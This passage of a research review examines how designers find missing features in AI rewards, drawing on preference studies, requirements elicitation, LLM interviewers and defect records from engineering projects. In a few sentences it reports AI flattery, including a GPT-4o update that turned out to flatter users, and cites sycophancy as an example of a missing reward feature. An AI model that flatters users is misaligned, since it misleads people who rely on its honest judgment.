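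Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked why they made a choice, they often answer with a plausible theory about why anyone would make it. In a test of this idea, participants read a job applicant's file and judged her on several qualities. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and participants reported how each detail had affected their judgments. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect judgments of this kind. The reports closely matched the guesses, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. The correlation between reported and actual effects was 0.94 for judgments of the applicant's intelligence, but −0.31 for how much participants liked her.

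Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review of earlier research was selective and that participants' sense of what the researchers expected could explain the results.

Newer evidence is more favorable to self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices, each between two homes or two movies described by nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was at least 0.80 in two studies of homes and 0.57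 for movies. Observers who saw all the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy estimated the weights less well, so the participants seem to have known something about their choices that observers could not work out.

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reports less encouraging results from four studies of school choice. Average correlations between stated and actual weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Because the measurements are noisy, even perfect self-knowledge would have produced a correlation of only about 0.79 in the first study. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, who compared the nine weights within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer compared different people's weights on the same attribute.

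In both projects the researchers supplied the attributes, so they tested whether people knew how much each one mattered to them, not whether people could name attributes missing from the list. Someone could do the first well and the second badly. For example, the robot's owner might know exactly how much an upright cup matters but never mention the laptop.

The stocking study also shows that people do not always value what influences their choices. Nobody wants stockings because they are at the right-hand end of a table, so a reward should not count position just because it affects ratings. It also should not count a finer knit just because shoppers gave that as a reason, since all four pairs had the same knit. Such explanations suggest features to check, but designers still need to test whether people want them.

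### Does giving reasons change the rating?

Asking people for reasons may also change the preference designers are trying to learn. In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university major. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students' ratings correlated with expert rankings of the five jams at 0.55 for those who wrote about their major and 0.11 for those who explained their tastes. Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect when 243 students chose college courses. They suggest that giving reasons can focus people on poor criteria, which then guide their choices.

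The MIT Press Reader's article disputes the popular lesson that thinking too much is bad. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, perhaps because they expected the researchers to check for consistency. Most of them also gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, when their memories of the earlier ones may have been unreliable. Five participants who wrote about each jam right after tasting it agreed more with the experts, but five is too few to settle the matter. The article also reports that an experiment with almost 400 participants did not support a related claim, that people choose better when distracted from thinking.

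Expert opinion is also a doubtful standard for what a student should enjoy. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that attitudes that change after people give reasons might be better informed, but argue that the change can have drawbacks. For AI training, it is probably safest to collect each rating before asking for reasons. The reasons can then suggest new features without changing the rating they accompany.

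### What if preferences form during the asking?

If writing about a jam can change how much someone likes it, people may not always have a settled preference to discover. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes the view that people often construct their preferences as they are asked about them. The main evidence comes from *preference reversals*, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite answers. For example, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a slim chance of a large prize, but demand a higher price to sell the second bet. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on how people are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in their later edited book of the same name, suggest that people sometimes build preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. A master list of objectives could be one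 such cue.

Constructed preferences can also be short-lived. Simon (2008) found that preferences shifted while people were making a decision, then returned to their original levels within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

Discovering a feature can therefore mean uncovering an existing concern or prompting a new one. The robot's owner would have been upset about a ruined laptop even if nobody had asked about it. The physician who wanted software for skin conditions, however, seems to have formed his main objective during the interview, and it may have been a better goal than his original one. People who grade AI outputs can also change their criteria as they grade.

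Designers can test a concern that someone picks from a list by checking whether it lasts and whether it appears under another method. A student who ticks "alumni support" could write a new list a month later without seeing the master list, and could also choose between schools that differ in their alumni support. If the concern appears both times, designers have good reason to treat it as the student's own, even if the master list first suggested it. Bond and colleagues' 2008 studies provide some evidence that such concerns last. After delays of five days to a week, students still gave high ratings to the objectives they had recognized, whereas the shifts in Simon's second experiment faded in less time. But the researchers showed the students the objectives again, so the students did not have to recall them unaided.

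## Which elicitation techniques bring out unspoken needs?

People who list what they want from a choice leave out about half of it, as Bond and colleagues found with business students. Requirements analysts therefore seldom rely on lists and instead ask follow-up questions, give people examples to sort, watch them work or show them a rough version of the product. These techniques suit different reasons why people leave needs unstated, and researchers have compared only some of the techniques.

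### How the techniques are meant to work

An analyst could try to learn in several ways that the coffee robot's owner never carries drinks over electronics.

In an *open interview*, the analyst has no fixed questions. If the owner mentions a crowded desk while describing a typical morning, the analyst can ask what is on it. This can bring out a need related to something the owner already wants to talk about. In a *structured interview*, the analyst asks everyone the same prepared questions, such as whether anything in the room has to stay dry. A direct question can bring out a need that seemed too obvious to mention, but someone has to think of the question first.

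In *laddering*, the analyst starts from something the person has said and repeatedly asks why it matters or how it would work. For example, the owner wants the cup to stay upright. When the analyst asks why, the owner says that coffee could spill. When the analyst asks why that would matter, the owner says that a spill ruined a keyboard last year. The "why" questions lead from the upright cup to a broader goal, protecting electronics, and "how" questions lead back to details such as how far from the laptop the cup should stay. The analyst records the answers as a tree.

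Two other techniques help when people have trouble putting a need into words. In *card sorting*, the owner sorts pictures of possible paths into piles and then names the piles. An owner who puts all the paths over the desk in one pile sees something in common among them, but may not look for a word for it until naming the pile. This works only if the pictures include paths over the desk. In *thinking aloud*, the owner carries a cup to the desk and voices every thought along the way. This reveals considerations that come to mind only during the task, though people may not mention habits they no longer notice.

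*Observation* doesn't require the owner to explain anything at first. An analyst who sees the owner take the long way around the desk three mornings in a row can ask about it afterward. But observation is slow, and the analyst learns nothing about situations that don't come up.

The remaining techniques concern a product that doesn't exist yet. A *scenario* is a step-by-step story about using it. The analyst might describe the arm swinging over from the cabinet with coffee while the owner is typing, and the owner may interrupt at that point. A *prototype* is a rough version that people can try. If the arm carries an empty cup over the keyboard and the owner reaches out to move the laptop, the analyst learns about the need without asking a question.

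### How interviews compare with the alternatives

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed experiments on these and similar techniques. The review covered 30 studies, selected from 564 candidate publications, that tested 43 techniques. It found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective, while card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to be less effective.

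Two years later, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos obtained publications that the first review could not, and added 13 studies. They again rated interviews the most effective technique in most situations, with laddering close behind. Laddering gathered fuller information than sorting but was harder to apply than an interview.

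The evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of studies. Few studies replicated another, and many did not report the means and variances needed to combine results statistically. The reviewers instead used a method close to *vote counting*, which tallies how many studies favor each technique. A tally doesn't account for the size of the difference between techniques, and it counts a study of ten people the same as a study of a hundred.

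The number of votes was also small. The finding that laddering beats sorting rests on two studies in favor and one that found no difference, all run by the same four researchers. To get comparable studies, Dieste and colleagues sometimes had to treat similar techniques as one, such as laddering and a version of it in which every branch of the tree splits in two. Only three of the nine publications they added contributed to the results, because the others were too weak or too different from the rest.

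A bigger problem for anyone looking for missing features is that these studies mostly measured how much information each technique produced, or how complete it was. An interview might yield 20 requirements that the owner would have put in an e-mail anyway, while a morning of observation yields 3 that the owner would never have mentioned. The interview would score higher on quantity, but the designers may have already known most of what it produced. The reviews' main conclusions also cover only interviews, laddering, sorting, thinking aloud and a group of rating techniques, so they don't rank observation or prototypes. The reviews support starting with an interview, but they don't establish which technique is best at finding unspoken needs.

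### Does an experienced interviewer find more?

Davis and colleagues also found that the analyst's experience didn't seem to matter, which goes against a common belief in the industry. Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, examined this more closely in 12 quasi-experiments with 124 participants, mainly master's students and people attending a requirements conference. (They are quasi-experiments because nobody can assign years of experience at random.)

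Each participant interviewed a researcher playing a client, either alone for 30 minutes or in a group for an hour, and then wrote a report. The researchers compared each report with a checklist of everything the client could have revealed. The client wanted software to control a battery-recycling machine, which few participants knew anything about, in 88 cases, and a text-messaging system, a familiar product, in the other 36. For each additional year of experience, the table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the share of checklist items found.

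| Type of experience | Battery recycling (unfamiliar) | Text messaging (familiar) |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | +0.5 | +4.4 |
| Requirements work | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Software development | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Any professional work | −0.5 | −2.6 |

With the unfamiliar product, all four types of experience together explained only 2% of the variation between participants. With the familiar one, interviewing experience seemed to help and general professional experience seemed to hurt, but neither result quite reached statistical significance. The estimates for text messaging come from 29 people with complete data, only one of whom had interviewed for five years or more. That is too little data to conclude that a ten-year veteran finds 44 points more than a beginner.

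The average score is more striking than the differences. Analysts reported only about 27% of the checklist, even though the clients had instructions to reveal as much as they could. Half an hour is short, and some items may have come up in conversation without making it into the report. Still, the clients knew much of what the analysts missed, could put it into words and were willing to share it, so that information was not tacit.

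Who played the client mattered a great deal. Aranda and colleagues put the difference between clients at roughly 18 to 26 percentage points, although the clients also differed in the language they used. *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2016) also found that the interviewee had a large effect, while the analyst's knowledge of the subject had only a small one. If this holds outside the laboratory, a designer with a limited budget may gain more from talking to a second person than from hiring a better interviewer.

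Preparation can also make up for a lack of experience. Aranda and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru in which 30 people tried to draw out an expert's decision rules. Novices using a structured interview did significantly better than experienced analysts using an unstructured one. In unstructured interviews, experienced analysts found only about 9% more than novices, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing the subject can even be a disadvantage. In another experiment, some analysts who knew the field well skipped questions because they were overconfident or short of time.

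The checklists covered concepts, processes and functions but left out non-functional requirements, such as how fast or pleasant a system should be. This limits what we can conclude about reward features from these results, because those requirements are often the ones that most resemble the qualities in a reward.

### Confusion as a clue

Interviewers also need to know when to ask a follow-up question. In their 34 simulated interviews, Ferrari and colleagues found that the analyst's own confusion was a useful signal. While listening, an analyst builds up a picture of the customer's goals and field, the requirements so far, and how the system might work. When a remark doesn't fit this picture, the customer often knows something the analyst doesn't.

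For example, one customer wanted an app to show both how long he would have to wait for a bus and where the bus was. The analyst couldn't see why anyone would need both. But the customer wanted to know whether a delay came from distance or traffic, because in heavy traffic he would go another way. In reward terms, the analyst's list of features included waiting time but not the cause of the wait, so giving waiting time more weight would not have helped this customer.

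Another customer wanted an app that told people which bin to put their packaging in. He remarked that users would not be fined for a mistake if the town had failed to label an item as recyclable. In his town, the bins stood inside apartment buildings and residents paid fines for recycling incorrectly. He took this for granted, but the analyst didn't know of anyone being fined for that, so the remark at first sounded wrong.

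This method fails when a remark makes sense to the analyst but he has misunderstood it. A mother asked for an automatic baby swing with movement that could "change", because her daughter liked novelty. The analyst assumed she meant the speed. He realized she meant the direction only when she later described sequences of swings in different directions. If the conversation had ended sooner, he would have written down the wrong requirement without ever feeling confused.

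A second listener can catch some ambiguities that the analyst misses. In *Interview Review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2017), other people went over interviews afterward and found such ambiguities in 46% of cases. That figure is preliminary, but a larger follow-up, *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018), also found a considerable number. Someone could still go back and ask about each one. Teams that collect written comments on AI outputs could similarly have a second person mark every comment that the current features don't explain.

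### Going aboard

DNV, the ship-certification company, had already tried several of these techniques before the researchers boarded any ships with its surveyors. Its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, wrote up what the surveyors needed, and tested new features with the same group over video calls every two or three months. The developers had never had such close contact with users, but they knew they were still filling gaps with their own assumptions, and they kept asking to visit a ship.

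Sporsem and colleagues, who are researchers rather than DNV developers, spent more than 80 hours observing surveyors at work. They crawled through storage tanks, climbed crane towers and sat through long drives to remote ports.

Surveyors often have to wait, perhaps while the crew tests a tank for dangerous gas, and they use the time to record the problems they have found so far. They could do this in DNV's software, but reaching the right menu took so many taps that they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. They needed a way to record a problem during a short, unpredictable pause. This need hadn't come up in interviews, where surveyors described their work as more regular than it was.

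Other needs were social. A surveyor relies on the captain and crew to open hatches, clear tanks and stop maintenance work, so the first job on board is to get along with them. They talk over coffee on the bridge, gathered around drawings and checklists on paper or on the surveyor's screen. The developers did not know that their software played a part in these conversations, and the surveyors thought them too informal to mention.

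Watching the surveyors did not make all of their knowledge explicit. One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding to check the lights certified for use around explosive gases, and went on to find many other faults. He attributed the decision to experience and a "gut feeling". The researchers could name some of the cues that surveyors use, including fresh paint, an untidy deck and a tense crew, but could not turn them into a procedure. They concluded that software should support this kind of judgment rather than try to replace it.

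Observation is expensive because it requires travel, safety equipment and developers' time. People may also change their behavior when someone is watching, and a visitor sees only what happens during the visit. Sporsem and colleagues argue that a few days on board would still have been worth it, because the insights could have saved many hours of development. They did not measure the savings, and nobody spent the same amount of time on interviews for comparison. The strongest evidence for observation is that DNV had already tried workshops, interviews and user tests, and had missed these needs.

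### Language models as interviewers

Companies can use chatbots to interview users when there are too many for human analysts to reach. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, by Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), was an early step towards this. Language models asked people open-ended questions, or showed them tricky cases, to learn preferences such as which articles they would like to read. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves, and participants reported that the exchange raised considerations they had not anticipated.

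*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) applied the idea to software requirements. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o interviewed 33 students who played the owner of a hair salon or a chain of ski resorts. The students worked from a written description, for which the researchers had listed 8 requirements (salon) or 12 (resorts). One version of the chatbot had a three-sentence prompt that told it to "bombard" the owner with questions, one or two at a time. It elicited 73.7% of the requirements, 60.9% fully and 12.8% partly. A version with a much longer prompt, full of advice from the literature on interviewing, elicited a smaller share. Reviewers rated both versions about as prone to common interviewing mistakes as trained student interviewers.

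About 15% of the questions from the chatbot's short-prompt version brought up something the owner had not mentioned, such as a loyalty program for the salon. Such questions might uncover a need no one had thought of, but they can also lead an owner to ask for something they don't need. Korn and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's suggestions sometimes influenced where the conversation went.

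*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gave much lower scores. It started with 101 detailed descriptions of websites. For each one, annotators wrote a short request that kept the main functions and dropped details such as what users could search by or what the pages should look like. This left 632 hidden requirements, about six per website. A language model played the customer and revealed a hidden requirement only when the interviewer asked a relevant question. A second model did the scoring.

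Seven models conducted the interviews, which had up to 20 questions each. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements, while Claude Opus 4.5 uncovered only 8%. Asking more questions was not enough, since GPT-5.2 used nearly all 20 every time and found 13%. Letting the models reason before each question made them more efficient but didn't reliably increase the number of requirements they found. Every model found 1% or less of the requirements about visual style.

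The simulated customer would have answered any relevant question, about colors as readily as about search filters, so the models must have rarely asked about style. Jin and colleagues interpret the style result as a structural weakness, but it doesn't necessarily show that subjective preferences are especially hard to draw out.

### Why 73.7% and 32% are not rival answers

The two tests differ in almost every respect, and most of the differences make the 2025 result higher.

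- Korn and colleagues counted everything on the owner's list, including the basic functions that an owner would mention first. In the website test, the opening request already contained those functions, and only the missing details counted.
- Their students could volunteer information. The simulated customer had to wait for the right question.
- The 73.7% includes requirements that the chatbot only partly elicited, and it comes from the better of two prompts.
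- The prompts were different. When researchers later ran the three-sentence prompt in the website test, it found 39% of the hidden requirements, compared with 13% for a plain instruction to interview the customer.

In the last comparison, adding a few words of instruction to the prompt tripled the score on the same test, but the score was still well below that of the students' interviews. The other differences on the list probably explain much of the remaining gap.

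*From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study by largely the same team, reports the 39% figure and introduces a more systematic interviewer called OntoAgent. OntoAgent works from an *experience ontology*, a three-level tree of things worth asking about. At the top are interaction, content and style. Below these are topics such as search, and below each topic are details such as sorting rules. A language model builds the lower levels from descriptions of other websites. During an interview, OntoAgent asks about the detail that seems most relevant, then reorders the rest. If the customer rejects a topic, it drops that part of the tree.

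| Interviewer in the website test | All hidden requirements found | Style requirements found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 13% | under 1% |
| Three-sentence prompt from Korn and colleagues | 39% | 9% |
| Prompt based on common interviewing mistakes | 52% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 55% |

Adding the tree alone, without the steps that choose and reorder questions, raised the score from 13% to 41%. The choice of language model mattered less. With six other models in place of GPT-5.1, OntoAgent scored between 55% and 68%. DeepSeek V3.2, which had done best without the tree, did worst with it. The results suggest that these interviewers struggled more with choosing what to ask about than with holding a conversation. This fits the earlier finding that novices with prepared questions could outdo experienced analysts without them. All the models tested date from January 2026 or earlier,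 and newer ones may well ask better questions unaided.

OntoAgent also had an advantage that a designer looking for a truly unanticipated feature would lack. It learned from descriptions in a separate part of the same collection as the test websites, and the top of its tree uses the same three categories that the annotators used to sort the hidden requirements. In effect, it had a good master list. A designer can use such a list to find features that their team has missed and other teams have already named. The list offers little help with a quality that appears in none of the descriptions.

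### Needs that are on nobody's list

More basically, the website test can't measure whether a conversation helps someone discover a need they had never thought of. Every hidden requirement comes from a complete description, so somebody had already put it into words. The simulated customer has these requirements from the start and reveals them when asked, so the score measures how well an interviewer gets a customer to disclose existing needs.

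The physician changed his main objective during an interview, but a simulated customer in his place would have had a fixed list of hidden requirements. If the new objective was not on that list, the analyst would have earned no credit for prompting it, and a question that would have changed a real person's mind would have counted as a wasted turn. The simulated customer is instructed to politely indicate that it doesn't care when a question is unrelated to its hidden requirements.

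Jin and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people, using 33 earlier interviews about the salon and the ski resorts. The simulation and the people agreed well on when to reveal a requirement (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.73). But those people were also playing roles from a written scenario, so the comparison could show only that the simulation discloses information realistically. Korn and colleagues' chatbot study had a similar limitation. The students who spoke to the chatbot could invent new wishes for the salon, but none of them had to run it, and a wish outside the list of eight could not raise the score.

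Another approach is to look for unstated needs in past conversations. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes LENS, a system tested at the cybersecurity company eSentire. LENS gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of 12 staff interviews and a description of the company's software tools. The model first extracted the requests people had made, then proposed others that their remarks implied. In one interview, staff discussed how team leads assess the analysts who respond to security threats. The leads spend about two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls. Nobody asked for help with this, but LENS proposed software to transcribe the calls and screen them for quality.

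LENS produced 104 such proposals. Two experts from the company, who did not co-author the study, judged on average that 75% would save time, and they found many of them novel. This is better evidence of discovery than a score against a fixed list, because no one had decided in advance what the model should find. However, the experts agreed only moderately. One expected a large time saving from 57% of the proposals and the other from 27%. Without a fixed list, the researchers also could not count the needs that LENS missed.

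A proposal can also save time without meeting a need. The template for justifying each proposal begins with the word "Automating", so the system looks for tasks that software could take over. It sometimes treated a mention of manual work as a request to automate it, despite instructions not to. Sivakumar and colleagues accept that their definition should also cover whether a proposal is ethical and acceptable to the people concerned. The call-screening idea, for example, may well save the team leads time, but the analysts whose calls it would monitor might care about privacy or fair treatment, and a search for tasks to automate is unlikely to reveal those concerns.

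## What comes to light only when a system is tested or used?

A team can interview users and watch them work, yet still learn of some needs only from complaints. A collection of such complaints can help show where the team's earlier work missed needs. Brüel & Kjær, a Danish maker of measuring instruments, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory both kept records detailed enough for researchers to trace where this happened.

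### Where the requirements got lost

One Brüel & Kjær product let engineers measure the sound around an object, such as a washing machine, and view the result in three dimensions. A few months after its release, programmers, testers, marketing staff and customers had filed about 800 problem reports. Lauesen and Vinter, in *Preventing Requirement Defects* (2001), examined every fourth report, 200 in all, and interviewed the developers about them. Of these, 107 were *requirement defects*, meaning that the product worked as its programmers intended but didn't suit its users or the software around it.

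The table shows how the requirements got lost. It adds up to more than 107 because some reports involved two losses.

| What happened to the requirement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Somebody recognized it, but the team ignored or forgot it | 21 |
| Nobody recognized it, though the need had existed all along | 24 |
| Developers knew of the need, which nobody had written down, but met it badly | 24 |
| Developers misread or wrongly implemented a written requirement | 14 |
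| The written requirement was wrong, or the team dropped it | 11 |
| Outside software was faulty, or developers misunderstood it | 20 |
| A market or another product changed during the project | 3 |

About 60% of the cases, the first three rows, concerned needs that nobody had written down. As Lauesen and Vinter point out, a traditional acceptance test would have caught none of them. In such a test, somebody checks the product against each written requirement, so unwritten ones go untested. For example, when users rotated the three-dimensional picture, the labels on its axes rotated too and could become unreadable. No requirement mentioned rotated labels, so the product could have passed every check with this fault. Similarly, a designer who grades a chatbot's answers only for accuracy and detail won't learn whether they flatter the user, however careful the grading.

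Reading the specification more closely would not have helped much either. Inspectors did this during the project and predicted 84 problems with wrong, missing or ambiguous requirements. Only two predictions matched defects in the sample, which suggests about eight matches among all 800 reports. Most of the other predicted problems did no harm because the developers had understood what the text meant.

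Of the 45 missing requirements in the first two rows, somebody already knew about 21. Better interviews would not have helped with those, since the team only had to keep track of them, but the team needed a way to discover the other 24.

### Scoring 44 ways to prevent the defects

Lauesen and Vinter worked with a third expert to find such a method. They listed 44 techniques, from focus groups to mathematical specifications. For each defect, the three agreed on the probability that each technique would have prevented it or caught it early, choosing from 0, 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95%. They then multiplied these probabilities by the hours each defect would have taken to handle and repair, and subtracted the hours needed to carry out the technique.

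Usability testing, in which people try out a product on everyday tasks, scored well when it used a working prototype. It was expected to prevent about 90 of the 800 reports and save 668 hours, while taking 329 hours to carry out. More than half of the techniques would have taken more time than they saved. For about a quarter of the requirement defects, even the best technique had at most a 20% chance of success.

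These scores are expert guesses, and they give discovery a low value. For 100 of the 107 defects, the experts assumed that prevention would save only five hours each, because the company usually patched late problems cheaply or told users to live with them. They did not count what a better product might have earned. Lauesen and Vinter also recommended studying users' tasks directly, although they could not justify this from the defect reports, because people who report faults in a product seldom add that a different product would have suited them better.

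### The sound meter and the chimney

The next project to try the advice was developing a portable sound meter. The developers expected customers to measure noise in houses and traffic, and thought anyone could imagine how they would do it. They decided to observe potential users anyway, and found a major demand for measuring noise on tall chimneys and ventilation shafts. The user climbs the steps on the outside, reaches an arm around the chimney to take readings, checks their quality and climbs back down.

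The planned meter was badly suited to use on a ladder. It was hard to carry up, it made the user answer several questions on screen before measuring, and its display appeared upside down to the climber. The developers added a carrying belt, a single button to start and stop measuring, with a sound to confirm it, and a display that could flip.

They also ran usability tests on mock-ups, which had carefully designed screens but no real functions. A working prototype had scored higher, but Lauesen and Vinter talked the developers out of it because teams are reluctant to throw away a prototype they have put so much effort into. The mock-ups took only a day or two to redesign. After testing them, the team completely replaced its first design and changed the second significantly.

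The experts had predicted that the two techniques would prevent 18% of usability defects. The new meter had about 70% fewer usability problems per screen than the company's earlier products.

| | Three-dimensional sound system | Earlier portable product | New sound meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer months | 77 | 20 | 19 |
| New screens | 45 | 6 | 23 |
| Requirement defect reports | 428 | 77 | 66 |
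| Usability reports | 288 | 41 | 43 |
| Usability reports per screen | 6.4 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

The 70% figure depends on dividing usability reports by screens. The new meter drew 43 reports and the earlier portable product 41, but the meter had almost four times as many screens. If some usability problems belong to a device as a whole, a product with only six screens, like the earlier one, will have many reports per screen whatever its developers do. The three-dimensional system counts against that explanation, because it had many screens and still averaged 6.4 reports on each. But its developers were also struggling with an operating system and a graphics package that were new to the company, while the meter reused familiar software. Lauesen and Vinter had expected small gains in overall performance and a different mix of defects. They could see neither in the figures, and concluded that the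 projects were too different to compare in that way.

The meter was nevertheless the company's first project to finish on time and without stress, and it sold twice as many units as the company's comparable products, at twice the price. Developers told an independent researcher that programming had been straightforward because the requirements were settled. When marketing staff asked for a new feature, the developers asked for a scenario in which it would be useful, and the marketing staff could rarely give one.

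A second team began the same way, but a new manager discarded its prototypes. The project went over budget and finished late, but the change of manager alone could have caused that, and nobody studied the project further. Sales also depend on much besides usability. The chimney is better evidence than any of the totals, because it shows a specific need that developers had missed until they watched users.

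### Surprises on spacecraft

Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (2003), studied systems that engineers cannot bring back for repair. They read 326 reports of software anomalies from the testing of NASA's twin Mars Exploration Rovers, and 189 reports of the most critical anomalies on seven other spacecraft after launch. An anomaly was anything that the staff did not expect, whether or not it was a fault. In 65 of the test reports and 25 of the flight reports, engineers had discovered a new requirement or learned something about an existing one. (The flight sample contains only critical reports, so these figures can't show whether testing or flight uncovers more.)

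Lutz and Mikulski sorted the 90 reports by what had come to light and what engineers did about it.

| Discovery and response | Testing | Flight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete requirement; engineers changed the software | 35 | 11 | Debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, which then had trouble working out its position. New software made it more robust to such events. |
| Unexpected interaction between requirements; engineers changed a procedure | 3 | 7 | Two streams of data sent at the same time caused a problem. A new procedure allowed only one at a time. |
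| Staff misunderstood correct behavior; engineers improved the documentation | 5 | 3 | Battery power dropped because staff misunderstood what a command would do. Engineers wrote the explanation into the flight rules. |
| Staff misunderstood correct behavior; engineers changed nothing | 22 | 4 | A tester expected a component that was off to reject commands. It carried them out when it restarted, as the requirements said it should. |

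Changing a procedure is cheaper and less risky than changing flight software, but it works only if operators remember the procedure every time. Some critical anomalies had happened because staff did not follow a procedure, and the people who know the reason for a rule may leave during a seven-year trip to Saturn. In a later version of the study, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) recommend changing the software instead, especially where a mistake would have severe consequences. The coffee robot's owner can similarly either add a laptop feature or remember to move the laptop before every delivery.

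The 11 software changes made in flight are the closest match to adding a feature to a reward. Lutz and Mikulski found in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* that all 11 introduced new requirements rather than correcting old ones. Seven dealt with rare events, and four compensated for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned. In those four cases, engineers gave the software a new task instead of repairing the hardware. The researchers doubted that better analysis before launch could have avoided most of these changes, because they involved subtle or rare combinations of circumstances. They still recommend more study of possible failures during development because of the consequences of a failure.

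### When the software was right and the tester was surprised

In 34 of the 90 reports, the software had behaved as its requirements specified. Lutz and Mikulski argue that a team should keep such reports, even if it wants a short list of bugs, because behavior that surprises a tester may later surprise an operator, with worse results.

One tester reset a counter, but the reading sent to the ground did not change. The tester had assumed the reading was the counter's current value, but it was the highest value so far, which the fault-protection software needed. An operator could easily make the same mistake during a mission. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. Engineers changed nothing in response to the report of this confusion or to three similar reports from flight, but according to all four reports, the confusion could recur on future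 spacecraft.

Such reports can also help with finding features, because a surprise shows that someone expected something different from the written requirements. In these cases the requirements were right and the tester needed an explanation, but in others the expectation may be the better requirement, and someone has to judge which is right. A surprise can also be too vague to act on. For example, some OpenAI testers felt that a GPT-4o update was slightly off before its release in 2025, and it turned out to flatter users.

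Nobody has measured how much trouble these reports prevent. Doing so would require a space mission to leave known confusions uncorrected and record what happened, and Lutz and Mikulski note that no project has offered.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Some late requirements might have been found earlier with more thought, while others may not occur to anyone until there is a working product. Berry, Lucena and colleagues try to separate the two in *Scope Determined (D) Versus Scope Determining (G) Requirements*. They define a system's *scope* as the set of requirements it implements. A further requirement is *scope-determined* if at least one requirement already in the scope needs it to work correctly. If none does, it is *scope-determining*, and adding it makes a different product.

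Berry and colleagues give the example of a calculator that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. Division fails without a check for division by zero, so that check is scope-determined. Exponentiation is scope-determining, because the four operations work without it. They argue that developers should look for every scope-determined requirement before writing any code, by asking what else each requirement implies, including exceptions and possible failures, then asking the same about each answer until nothing new turns up. Requirements that would change the scope go on a list for later versions.

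Berry and colleagues support this advice by reinterpreting earlier case studies. In one, a company told its developers to copy an existing web page and gave them no other specification. The developers delivered six months late, and testers logged 681 problems within three months. An employee traced the first 100 and attributed 37 to missing requirements and 63 to programming errors. Berry and colleagues class all 37 as scope-determined. But the whole task was to copy a page, so anything missing from the copy was in scope by definition, and they could hardly have classed the 37 differently.

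In a successful project, a student wrote 11 versions of the user's manual for a drawing program before she began designing it. The manual took almost five months instead of the planned two, but programming went so smoothly that she still finished on schedule. Her customer, Berry, was also her supervisor and knew from earlier prototypes what he wanted, an advantage that few designers looking for a missing feature have.

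*Overview and Admin Notes*, a set of course notes by Berry (2025), reports a larger count. Anzira Rahman, who had worked at the company concerned, classified 134 defect reports about missing requirements from 16 projects. She judged that 129 of them, or 96%, were scope-determined. The share was almost the same whether a project tried to specify everything at the start or worked in short rounds.

These numbers depend heavily on who classifies the requirements. Rahman found only 5 scope-determining requirements among the 134, but four colleagues who had never worked at the company found 9, 12, 41 and 48. For the 66 reports from projects that specified everything first, Berry (2021) had counted 10 in *Distribution of Requirements Defects*, while Rahman's 3% amounts to 2. Her knowledge of the company makes her count more credible, although she settled about two dozen uncertain cases after discussing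 them with Berry. A list of defects probably also overrepresents scope-determined requirements, because users will report a calculator that crashes but may not report that they would like exponentiation.

### Which kind is a missing feature?

A reward with a missing feature keeps producing scores, so the problem is less visible than when a calculator divides by zero. Suppose the robot's reward includes only two features, keeping the cup upright and keeping it near the table. The robot can satisfy both while carrying the cup low over a laptop, so distance from the laptop is scope-determining relative to those two features. But the reward is meant to get coffee to somebody working at a desk, and a delivery that ruins the laptop has gone wrong. Relative to that purpose, the same feature is scope-determined.

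Flattery is similar. A response can contain helpful detail and still flatter, but a chatbot that praises everything doesn't give a useful answer to somebody who asks whether a draft is any good. Many harmful omissions are probably like this, so designers should apply Berry and colleagues' questions to the reward's purpose as well as the features already in it. Designers who ask what could go wrong when a robot carries hot coffee to a desk might well think of the laptop without any feedback.

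Other features change the purpose, and those are harder to deduce. The developers could not have predicted the chimneys by thinking about how to measure traffic noise. Once they knew about the chimneys, they could deduce the belt, the single button and the flipping display from what a climber has to do. One discovery about how people use a system can therefore let designers work out several features.

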